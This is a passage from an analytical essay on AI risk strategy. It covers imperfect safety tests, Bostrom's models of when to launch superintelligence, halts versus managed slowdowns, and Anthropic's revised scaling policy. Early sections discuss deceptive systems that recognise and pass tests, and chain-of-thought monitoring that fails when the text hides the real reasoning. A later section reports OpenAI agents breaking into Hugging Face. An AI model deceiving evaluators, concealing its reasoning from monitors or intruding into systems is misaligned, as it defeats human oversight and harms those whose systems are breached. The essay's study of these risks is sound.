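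More generally, under these assumptions the test lowers the risk only if

probability of deployment without the test > share of deceptive systems the test misses

The probability of deception doesn't affect this condition, because it multiplies both sides. In the example, the test helps if the company had more than a 40% chance of deploying anyway. In a race between companies, that chance is probably high, so even a poor test may help. The same test would do harm at a company that would otherwise have stopped.

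A test is most dangerous when it fails more often than its users realize. If the company had no test and a 50% chance of deploying, it had a 15% chance of deploying a deceptive system. If it then trusts a test that every deceptive system can recognize and pass, that 15% doubles to 30%. Anthropic could have made a mistake like this if it had accepted Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% at face value.

One commenter on Nanda's 2025 post thought that even very successful interpretability could leave people with a dangerously misaligned system if there were no progress on the rest of alignment. The commenter also worried that even if chain-of-thought monitoring worked 99.999% of the time, people would end up delegating parts of the oversight in ways that could fail differently.

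Companies can avoid most of this harm by treating a failed test as a reason to stop and never treating a passed test as a reason to go ahead. In the example, a company with a 50% chance of deploying would then deploy a deceptive system only 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4). This fits Nanda's advice to use interpretability without expecting high reliability from it. But companies usually pay for tests because they want to release something, and their employees may find it hard to ignore a good result.

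### Systems that are almost aligned

A near miss is an outcome in which AI systems are aligned well enough to keep people alive but still give them a terrible future. A system whose goals included keeping humans alive but not protecting their freedom or preventing their suffering might produce one. If such futures are worse than extinction, a technique that only partly aligns AI could do more harm than one that fails completely.

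Unlike the other possible harms, this one depends on p(doom). We can extend Christiano's threshold model to have two thresholds for the quality of alignment, one unit apart. Quality below the lower threshold leads to human extinction, quality between the two leads to a near miss, and quality above the higher one leads to a good future. We assume the final quality follows a logistic distribution with a spread of 1. The table shows what happens when research raises the average quality by one unit.

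| | Extinction | Near miss | Good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, before | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| Pessimist, after | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| Optimist, before | 12% | 15% | 73% |
| Optimist, after | 5% | 7% | 88% |

Both people expect more good futures, but the pessimist also expects more near misses, because alignment starts so far below the first threshold that many improvements get it past that threshold but not the second. For the pessimist, near misses rise by 7.8 points and good futures by 7.2. If near misses are as bad as good futures are good, and extinction counts as zero, the pessimist should slightly prefer no progress. The optimist should welcome progress whatever value near misses have, as long as they are no better than good futures.

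The gap between the thresholds is invented, and a narrower one would make near misses rarer. Near misses may also be much less bad than the argument assumes. One forum user compared alignment to an exam that humanity might pass, avoiding quick extinction, without earning the extra marks needed for a flourishing future. People might then be powerless but not miserable, which would still be an existential catastrophe but could be better than extinction. Another user replied that the extra questions are part of the main exam, and that everyone who gets them wrong still dies, only more slowly. Neither had evidence of how an almost aligned system would treat people.

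The argument is also much weaker against some techniques than others. Training a system on human values could leave it with a distorted version of them. Monitoring and interpretability help people notice and stop a dangerous system without giving it new goals. A pessimist who worries about near misses therefore has more reason to work on detecting misalignment than on reducing it a little.

### Three questions to ask about a technique

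Whether an imperfect technique is better than none depends on what it changes if it works, who becomes less cautious because of it, and whether anyone would notice if it failed. A technique doesn't help if its results would not affect any decision. It can do harm if it gives false assurance or leads developers to deploy a system too early. People can correct a failure they notice, but otherwise it might remain until the first critical attempt.

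| Technique | What changes if it works? | Who might relax? | Would anyone notice if it failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing a model's awareness of tests | Developers see misconduct that the tests had missed and can retrain or delay the model | Company leaders, if the new score is low | Perhaps not, because a low score could mean a safe model or a failed method |
| Monitoring the chain of thought | People can stop some harmful plans before the system acts | Staff who give the system more freedom because someone is watching | Not if the text leaves out the real reasoning |
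| Training on human feedback | The model refuses more dangerous requests and follows instructions better | Customers and companies, because the model seems helpful and honest | Users notice bad answers but may not notice skillful deception |

The answers also depend on who uses the technique. If a company will release its model next month regardless, suppressing the model's awareness of tests is unlikely to make anyone much less cautious, and it might expose a problem that persuades someone to delay. A company that has promised to wait until its tests look good needs far better evidence that the technique works. Developers can get some of that evidence by planting known flaws in a model and checking whether the technique finds them, as in the exercise with the hidden goal. They should do this before they see the score for the model they want to release, because a good score will make them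 less inclined to look for faults in the method.

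## Does the right strategy change if the risk is 20% rather than 90%?

Reducing the risk by one percentage point is equally valuable whether the risk starts at 20% or 90%, so people with very different estimates can often support the same projects. The level of risk matters more when safety requires giving up something else people want, such as the benefits of superintelligence, or when a plan puts humanity's existing chance of survival at risk.

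### Choosing what to work on

In a forum discussion about p(doom), the original poster argued that estimates more precise than an order of magnitude probably make no difference to priorities. The poster didn't think any other risk had more than a 1% chance of causing extinction or permanent collapse, so showing that the risk from AI exceeds 1% would be enough to make it the most important existential risk. By this argument, someone who puts the risk at 20% and someone who puts it at 90% should both put AI first, and neither needs to spend much time refining the number.

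A commenter replied that people disagree even about the order of magnitude of the risk. Some say 1% and others 0.1%, and it is often unclear whether they mean the next 10 years or the next 80. The comparison with other risks also depends on whether the collapse of civilization, or the death of 90% of humanity, counts as existential. The commenter added that a risk's tractability matters as well as its size. The post's author agreed, and knew of no work that directly estimated how much different projects lower p(doom).

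That last objection is serious, but it applies equally at 20% and 90%. The claim about other risks is also doubtful, since Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next century. But both 20% and 90% are far above that, so AI remains the largest risk on either estimate.

The ranking of projects within AI safety can also stay the same whether the risk is 20% or 90%. If one project cuts the risk by 2% of its current level and another by 1%, the first is twice as good at any p(doom). Work on improving the futures in which humanity survives is an exception, because it loses value as survival becomes less likely.

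### How much risk is superintelligence worth?

Whether to build superintelligence at all does depend on the level of risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out how much risk people alive today should accept to get it. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he instead compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

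In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. He assumes that aligned superintelligence would cure aging and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, and x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

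(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%, so people at 20% and 90% should both launch.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. Bostrom calls the figure conservative, but IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* notes that he offers no clinical evidence for it. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%, so someone who puts the risk at 20% should launch and someone who puts it at 90% should not.

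People could also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed fraction g of its current level each year, while people go on dying at the usual rate. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date gives the level of risk at which to stop waiting:

acceptable risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r = −ln(1 − g). The starting risk does not appear in the formula. It determines how long people should wait, but not how much risk they should finally accept.

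| Yearly fall in the risk | Acceptable risk at launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 26 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |

These figures come from the formula and nearly always match the table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* where the two overlap. An exception is a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, for which the table gives a wait of 14.3 years but the formula gives about 31.

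It makes sense to wait longest when safety research makes steady but slow progress. Waiting achieves nothing if there is no progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching at once gives people an average of 700 more years of life, and waiting 8.8 years gives them 774. Waiting 50 years would cut the risk to below 4%, but 71% of the people now alive would die first, and the average would fall to about 414 years.

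In Bostrom's model, if people value each future year 3% less than the year before and safety research makes no progress, the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 44%. In his table, the best choice under these assumptions is to launch immediately at a 20% risk and never to launch at 50%. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the break-even risk rises to about 72%.

Bostrom's more elaborate models assume that safety research speeds up for a while once researchers have the finished system to study. In one of them, the system is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the next year, then more slowly. The best pause before deployment is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and five years if it starts at 95%. Bostrom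 sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability, then be ready to slow down before deploying it.

He doesn't claim that this settles policy. A real pause could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, push development into military programs or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause until it has used up its lead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

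Bostrom also defines p(doom) more narrowly than most, counting only human extinction or, more generally, the expected share of people who die when superintelligence is launched. If half of the people alive would die in a takeover, as Greenblatt guesses, a 90% risk of takeover is a p(doom) of only 45% by Bostrom's definition. Bostrom even suggests that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100%. That requires the survivors of a takeover to get the long lives that aligned superintelligence was supposed to provide, and his models don't show that they would.

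### Future generations and consent

Bostrom deliberately leaves out people who don't exist yet, although much of his earlier work was about them. When Steven Levy of Wired objected that nobody else would be born after extinction, Bostrom answered that he was asking instead what would be best for people alive today. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* quotes the exchange.

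Including future people changes the result enormously, because individual deaths during a delay don't stop humanity from having a future. Only extinction does. Let h be the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and suppose that a successful launch removes it. Humanity's chance of survival is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

h / (h + r)

With Stern's 0.1% a year for h and safety progress of 10% a year, the acceptable risk is about 0.9%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's model. Reducing the risk to that level takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20% and 43 years from 90%, so people with either estimate should wait for decades. The choice of whose interests count lowers the acceptable risk by a factor of about 20, whereas p(doom) has no effect on it because the starting risk doesn't appear in this formula either.

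Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also compares the danger of waiting with the danger of launching. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish actors should accept a higher risk, so better safety techniques might tempt them to launch when they would otherwise wait.

One commenter used Bostrom's model to compare risking everyone's death with killing some people for certain. In the example with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, people launch at a risk of 32%. For the expected lifespan of people alive today, a 32% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 32% of people. Almost everyone would consider it monstrous to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live longer. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse,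 because the survivors of the killing could still have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the simple model isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. His point about inequality partly answers the objection. The second deal is horrifying partly because some people die for the benefit of others. In the gamble everyone faces the same odds, but that doesn't make it fair to people who never agreed to it.

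Haggstrom's main concern in *Full speed ahead!* is consent, and he says Bostrom's silence about it suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset." If most people were asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, he expects they would think the question was mad. He cites no survey, and some people who are old or ill might well accept. Bostrom notes that such people should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Haggstrom thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban.

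In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote that people have wishes that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand. He thought the surgery comparison ignored the patient's own preferences. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that analyzing the tradeoffs can inform it. He added that, all things considered, he doesn't endorse the focus on existing people, but sees it as one part of a more plausible view.

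Another critic thought that this focus on people alive now determines the answer in advance. Earlier generations reasoning the same way would have bet everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might exist in thousands of years. The critic agreed, but replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. This reply is strong because, if enough future people could exist, giving their interests even a little weight would be enough to outweigh the interests of people alive now.

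### Gambles that only a pessimist should take

Suppose a plan has a 20% chance of bringing humanity's chance of survival to 50% and otherwise reduces it to zero. It leaves humanity with

0.2 × 50% = 10%

If p(doom) is 95%, the plan doubles the chance of survival from 5% to 10%. At exactly 90% it makes no difference, at 40% it cuts the chance of survival from 60% to 10%, and at 20% it cuts it from 80% to 10%. A measure that removes a point of risk helps at any of these estimates, but this plan can be the best available option for someone with a very high p(doom) and a disaster for someone with a lower one.

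Uncertainty makes such plans worse than they look to a pessimist. Suppose someone thinks the chance of survival is 5%, but it might really be 60%, and a plan would make it 10% in either case. The plan gains five points if the lower figure is right and loses 50 if the higher one is. It is worth pursuing only if they are more than about 91% confident in the lower figure. Few people can be that sure of a p(doom), so "playing to your outs" is safer when it doesn't undermine other people's ways of preventing catastrophe.

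Shlegeris described a realistic gamble of this kind in a 2023 talk. He imagined a company about to build AI powerful enough to transform the world. The company fears that if it doesn't use the system, less careful developers will cause a catastrophe with theirs. But if it does use the system, perhaps to speed up alignment research or strengthen computer security, the system might take over. He guessed a 10–20% chance of takeover if companies deployed such systems within ten years and followed the sort of plan he outlined.

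Whether the company should deploy depends on the risk if it doesn't. If rivals have a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe and deployment would lower the total risk to 20%, refusing is more dangerous. But if rivals pose only a 5% risk, deploying would make the company the main danger. A company with a commercial reason to deploy also has a reason to overestimate the risk from its rivals, so outsiders should check its estimate.

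### Many measures or a halt?

MacAskill puts the existential risk from AI takeover at about 1–40% and recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. He thinks many technical and political measures would each help a bit and that many of them are easy. These include ways to slow the period when AI rapidly improves itself. He also wants people to avoid measures that worsen other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, think doom is close to certain unless governments impose a halt.

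A reviewer of their book who agrees with MacAskill gave a p(doom) of 2.6% for misaligned AI. It is the product of five chances that something fails to prevent doom:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

The reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, a 70% chance that current training methods avoid catastrophic misalignment, and a 70% chance that better methods work if those fail. If both fail, the reviewer sees a 60% chance that near misses persuade people to shut the AI down, and a 20% chance that it couldn't disempower humanity even if they don't. The reviewer worries that people who expect doom will push for a ban and treat everything else as futile.

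That conclusion doesn't follow from the size of the estimate, because the same improvement can be worth more to a pessimist, as with the four routes to survival. Making the better alignment methods ten percentage points more likely to work lowers the reviewer's p(doom) by 0.9 points. If each of the five safeguards had a 10% chance of working, p(doom) would be 59%, and the same improvement would lower it by 6.6 points. Yudkowsky and Soares reject most partial measures because they doubt that effort can change the risk, which is a separate belief from thinking the risk is high.

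The level of risk does affect how much people should be willing to pay for a halt. As an invented example, suppose a halt would lower the risk to 10% once development resumed, but has a 15% chance of becoming permanent or ending in some other way that forfeits most of the future's value. The chance of a good outcome is then

0.85 × 0.9 = 76.5%

That is a large improvement for someone with a p(doom) of 90%, who otherwise expects a 10% chance of a good outcome. For someone with a p(doom) of 20%, it is slightly worse than carrying on. The break-even point is a p(doom) of 23.5%. But if better design cut the chance of a permanent halt to 5%, the total would rise to 85.5%, and people with a p(doom) of 20% should support it too.

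Some people argue that a risk of 10–20% already justifies stopping, because no company has the right to expose the whole species to a one in ten chance of death. Shlegeris came close to this view when he published his talk, writing that he had lost sight of "how objectively terrible" a 10–20% chance of takeover is, and that it was unacceptable for companies to impose such a risk on the world. That range had come to feel low because his own estimate had once been much higher, and he spent a lot of time arguing with people who still had much higher estimates. He realized his mistake mostly by talking to Greenblatt and to Beth Barnes, who was working on safety standards for AI companies.

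Shlegeris now thought that people should perhaps aim for coordination that would bring the overall risk down to 1%. Companies could spend a decade instead of a year automating research and development, and find much better arguments that their systems were safe. If they were going to deploy anyway, he still wanted them to follow a plan at least as good as his, since he expected them to do something even riskier. Someone can think a 10–20% risk is intolerable and still work to get the risk down to that level.

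Shlegeris also wrote that the benefits of advanced AI are not large enough to justify a massive risk just to get them ten years sooner. In Bostrom's basic model, however, a ten-year delay that cut the risk from 15% to 1% would lower the average life expectancy of people alive today from 1,190 years to about 1,088, because 22% of them would die while they waited. The same delay would raise humanity's chance of survival from 85% to 98%, even with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Shlegeris and Bostrom could agree on all these probabilities and still disagree about the delay, because they would be counting different people.

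### A halt or a managed slowdown?

MIRI's proposed treaty is the most developed plan for a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. The treaty has no end date, but an international body would decide when to change the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares do seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of people genetically engineered to be more intelligent.

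Before *AI 2040* appeared, one of its authors, Thomas Larsen, discussed the treaty with Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong. Larsen defended Plan A, the managed slowdown. Arnold didn't see why its supporters considered a halt so different, since he expected a halt in practice to be Plan A followed by "like 2-3 more steps." Nobody thinks governments will adopt either plan all at once. They would start with whatever cooperation they could get and build on it, and Arnold saw no reason why the last few steps should be especially hard once they had carried out all of Plan A. He suspected that people were comparing a clumsy campaign for a halt with a skillful one for Plan A.

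Larsen partly agreed about the politics. He thought a halt would probably be a bit harder to achieve, though he wasn't sure, because it might appeal more to people who dislike technology in general. He objected mainly to the length of the halt. Over 30 years, countries or companies could pull out at a bad moment, and such agreements often broke down in his team's war games. He strongly favored making it harder to leave.

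If an agreement has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 72% chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040, as Plan A requires, but only a 40% chance of lasting 30 years. A halt that collapses after 20 years may still have allowed useful research. But Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving during the halt, AI could advance much faster afterward than if development had never stopped.

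The other main disagreement was about safety research during the delay. Larsen thinks people can plausibly control AI systems considerably more powerful than today's and use them for important safety work, though he isn't confident of this. He thinks MIRI's treaty would slow practical safety research, and he counts this as a major point against it. People who favor a halt tend to think any AI capable of the hardest parts of that research would already be too dangerous to trust. If the world could manage to wait for enhanced human intelligence, Larsen would be happy to do so, and he sees this as a fallback if controlling AI doesn't work.

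They also differed about how a halt should end. Larsen complained that MIRI's treaty has no good exit plan, and that if the international body began to approve AI development, the world would be back in Plan A. Arnold replied that the body could judge the evidence for safety once developers had some, and that people would know more by then than anyone planning now. His reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address Bostrom's worry that an open-ended ban becomes permanent because nobody ever feels ready to lift it.

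An invented example shows how the choice depends on conditional risks. Suppose a 30-year halt has a 40% chance of lasting, the risk is 5% if it does, and the world returns to a race if it doesn't. Someone who agrees with Lifland that a race carries a 75% risk should expect a total risk of

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 75% = 47%

This is worse than the 28% he gives for Plan A. Someone who puts the risk at 95% in a race and 80% in a managed slowdown should expect a 59% risk from the halt, which is lower than the risk from the slowdown. This person is more pessimistic about every option, but prefers the halt because they think a slowdown removes so little of the risk.

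Arnold wondered whether the disagreement was also about how bad a takeover would be, since some people expect AI systems to leave humans alive with a small share of the universe's resources. Larsen said this would still be an existential catastrophe, and Greenblatt said it made almost no difference to his choice of strategy. Another participant explained that if people only want the plan with the lowest chance of takeover, its severity can't affect which plan they choose. Severity matters when they weigh that chance against something else, such as the danger that one country dominates the world. Larsen thought superintelligence under Chinese control would be worse, but he was willing to make concessions on that point to improve the odds of alignment.

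## Should AI companies be judged by the risk they remove or the risk that remains?

Governments can slow or halt AI development for everyone, but a company mainly controls its own conduct. People judge that conduct by two standards: whether the company makes the risk lower than it would otherwise be (a relative standard) and whether the remaining risk is acceptable (an absolute standard).

Suppose a careful developer lowers the world's risk of existential catastrophe from 50% to 45%. It easily passes the relative standard, since a five-percentage-point reduction saves up to 400 million lives in expectation, but it fails the absolute standard because hardly anyone would call a 45% risk acceptable. Conversely, a company that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.5% passes an absolute standard of 1% but fails the relative one because it makes the world more dangerous.

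The two standards conflict most for people who think the risk is high and that companies can change it. Someone with a p(doom) of 0.5% may think a careful company meets both standards, while someone who expects a company's safety work to achieve nothing, as Ana would, thinks it meets neither.

An absolute standard can apply to the whole world's risk or only to the part that one company creates. Suppose the careful developer's own systems have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, while its research and example cut the chance that rivals cause one from 50% to 42%. If the two dangers are independent, the total risk is

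1 − 0.95 × 0.58 ≈ 45%

A rule that no company may create more than a 1% risk would stop this developer. If the developer then lost its good influence and nobody stopped its rivals, the total risk would return to 50%. If the same rule bound every company, it would make the world much safer.

The relative standard has a different weakness because its result depends on the alternative used for comparison. If the developer had never existed, the risk would be 50%. Another alternative is for the developer to stop building more capable systems and continue its safety research. That would remove its own 5%, and the total would fall below 45% as long as the developer kept more than about 64% of its influence on rivals. A company can therefore make the world safer than it would be otherwise and still be choosing the worse of its own options.

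### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks that matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the safeguards were meant to keep risk at an acceptable level, which is an absolute standard.

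Anthropic had promised to make the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now argues that "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole." It reasons that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

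Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes nonbinding safety goals for itself and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. For the industry, it still recommends an absolute standard, under which every frontier developer should give a strong argument that its systems won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic would like outside bodies, probably with government backing, to decide which arguments are good enough.

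The risk reports must also state how much risk remains after safeguards. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic promises to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. It may still go ahead on the basis of a "marginal risk analysis," an argument that its systems' risks look smaller given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. In effect, Anthropic still describes risk in absolute terms but now decides what to do about it in relative terms. When it relies on such an analysis, it has to explain how it compares with competitors, what good its continued work does, and how it has warned the public and pushed for regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

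Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving AI that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost or that roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait for a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, which many people with a high p(doom) expect. Anthropic remains free to pause in that situation, as Anthropic (2026) made clearer in an April revision, but it has not promised to.

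### Anthropic's and Karnofsky's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. Tests had not clearly shown whether models crossed the policy's thresholds. Governments had acted slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. And a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards the policy would require at higher levels. For example, the research organization RAND considers it currently impossible to secure a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers.

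Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gives a fuller defense in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In 2023 he had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies. He says they were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. Other early supporters expected more. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued that policies like Anthropic's reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely if safeguards weren't ready.

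According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The old policy would then have required protection against state-backed attackers. He thought the company could achieve this in time only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by limiting its products so severely that the effect would be similar. He doubted that this would make anyone safer, because he thought some companies close behind would see an opportunity and the public would probably think Anthropic was deluded.

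Karnofsky also thinks the pledge distorted judgments inside Anthropic. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have severe consequences for the company, so staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure, and he expects the reports to be more honest without it.

He generally aims to get as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain." He compares the new goals to a personal record, because a runner does better by trying for one than for a world record. His playbook of modest measures follows this reasoning. He again rejects the version of the success curve in which companies must either do dramatically better or face near-certain disaster. If he is wrong about that, an achievable goal may be worth very little.

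The best evidence for Karnofsky's approach is Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. He says the policy made many departments cooperate on blocking help with chemical and biological weapons, and that Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like it. One critic, who reported spending only about five hours on the question, replied that anyone can still jailbreak any model with about ten hours' work, which would barely slow down a serious attacker. Karnofsky himself isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

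### Does the new standard solve the problem?

Much of Anthropic's case rests on uncertainty. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Karnofsky calls this the grey zone and expects it to last a long time. Suppose the evidence is compatible with any risk from 0.5% to 10%, and the limit is 1%. A company that must show it is below the limit has to stop, while one that stops only when someone shows it is above the limit can continue. Which rule is right depends on who should bear the burden of proof, not on the uncertainty itself, and the people exposed to the risk have a good claim that the company should bear it.

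A relative standard also needs evidence that is even harder to get. To know whether it lowers the total risk, Anthropic has to estimate how dangerous its rivals are and what they would do if it stopped. Karnofsky concedes that it is very hard to know how good competitors' safeguards are, or even how capable their unreleased models are. Staff may also still feel pressure to skew their assessments, since they now have a reason to overstate the danger from rivals' models instead of understating the danger from their own.

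Critics objected at least as much to the broken promise as to the new standard. The person who questioned the jailbreak results said that Anthropic employees had claimed more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and had dismissed warnings that the company could never meet its own security requirements. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, but Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing.

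Yudkowsky wrote that he had never put any faith in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and so didn't feel betrayed. In the discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader asked where he had called the policy empty beforehand. The blogger thezvi thought Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, but gave the company some credit for doing so openly instead of breaking them quietly just before a release.

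The loss of trust matters under a relative standard too. A company lowers the risk from its rivals partly by making promises that others can copy or rely on, and each promise it withdraws makes the next one less useful. Karnofsky answers that the pledge would have collapsed anyway, and that abandoning it at the last moment would have done more damage. He may be right about this pledge, which required something close to impossible. It would still have been better not to let people believe in it for two and a half years.

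Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky disclosed in *We're Not Ready* that he also had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He said at the time that the world would pause if it were up to him, but he was less sure that a partial pause would be good. His doubts about stopping alone therefore go back some years, and they are consistent with wanting everyone to stop.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

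OpenAI made its precautions depend on its competitors before Anthropic did. In April 2025, it updated its Preparedness Framework and announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective," presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

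Google DeepMind has written that some safeguards do much less good if only one company uses them, and that whether it adopts its own protocols might depend on whether others adopt similar ones. A review of its April 2026 framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

These arguments are much stronger for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from one unprotected model, a second model of the same ability adds little, since the terrorist needs only one. A takeover is different, because each powerful system might attempt one. Two systems that each have an independent 10% chance of taking over create a total risk of

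1 − 0.9² = 19%

The second system adds nine percentage points of risk, almost as much as it would if the first didn't exist. So a rival's carelessness is a poor excuse for a company to be careless too. It can justify building the second system only if that system, or the company behind it, reduces the danger from the first.

If rivals already create a 90% risk, though, the same system adds only one percentage point, and a company with a very high p(doom) could use this to excuse almost anything. That excuse holds only while rivals remain that dangerous, so a company that expects to keep its system running should judge it partly by how dangerous it would be if the risk from rivals had been dealt with.

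### The pauses and pacing statements of 2026

Karnofsky predicted in February that no frontier AI company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work without waiting for all their rivals to do the same. OpenAI paused some of its training more than once after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it later shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic paused some of its training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error.

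Both companies stopped work that they considered too dangerous, which fits the absolute standard, but a company that cares only about relative risk would also stop to repair a faulty system if the delay barely set it back. The two standards differ when a pause would let less careful rivals overtake, and there is no sign that these pauses did. The pauses do show that a company can stop some work by itself without giving up its place at the frontier. They don't refute Karnofsky, who was talking about significant slowdowns required by a written policy.

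The employees' letter to the US government, "Pacing the Frontier," addresses the total risk, which no single company controls. Slowing down is better than racing, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining risk will be acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar approach in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier," where he seeks to gain an extra year or two.

Lifland's estimates give a sense of how much that might achieve. His Plan B gains one or two years over the race in Plan D, and he puts the risk of takeover at 50% instead of 75%. If the extra time accounted for the whole difference, Amodei's proposal would remove 25 percentage points of risk, an enormous gain by the relative standard. But Amodei could not defend the remaining 50% risk by an absolute standard. The comparison is rough because Plan B also involves sabotaging China's AI program, and Amodei may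 think the starting risk is much lower.

OpenAI's call for safety cases before frontier training comes closest to an absolute standard. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. If developers had to make one before training, uncertainty would count against them, and they couldn't defend their own risks by pointing to a more reckless rival. But "safe enough" could mean a 0.01% risk or a 10% risk, and a developer that judges its own case has a reason to be lenient. A company can also sincerely recommend an absolute standard for the industry and decline to apply it alone, as Anthropic's policy shows.

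### Working at a company you think is dangerous

Employees can be judged by either standard too. Someone may put p(doom) at 50%, think the company is part of the problem, and still take a job there because they expect to make the outcome slightly better. They might develop safeguards that the company would otherwise lack, argue for caution internally, or notice dangers that outsiders can't see. If the company will build powerful AI with or without them, refusing the job doesn't remove the risk the company creates.

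Shlegeris has said that, as an alignment researcher, he tries to help developers make the best of whatever situation they are in, and regards preventing a desperate situation as other people's job. That division of labor is reasonable if other people are doing that job and the researcher doesn't make it harder. By his own account, though, this view of his role was one reason he came to see a 10–20% risk of takeover as low.

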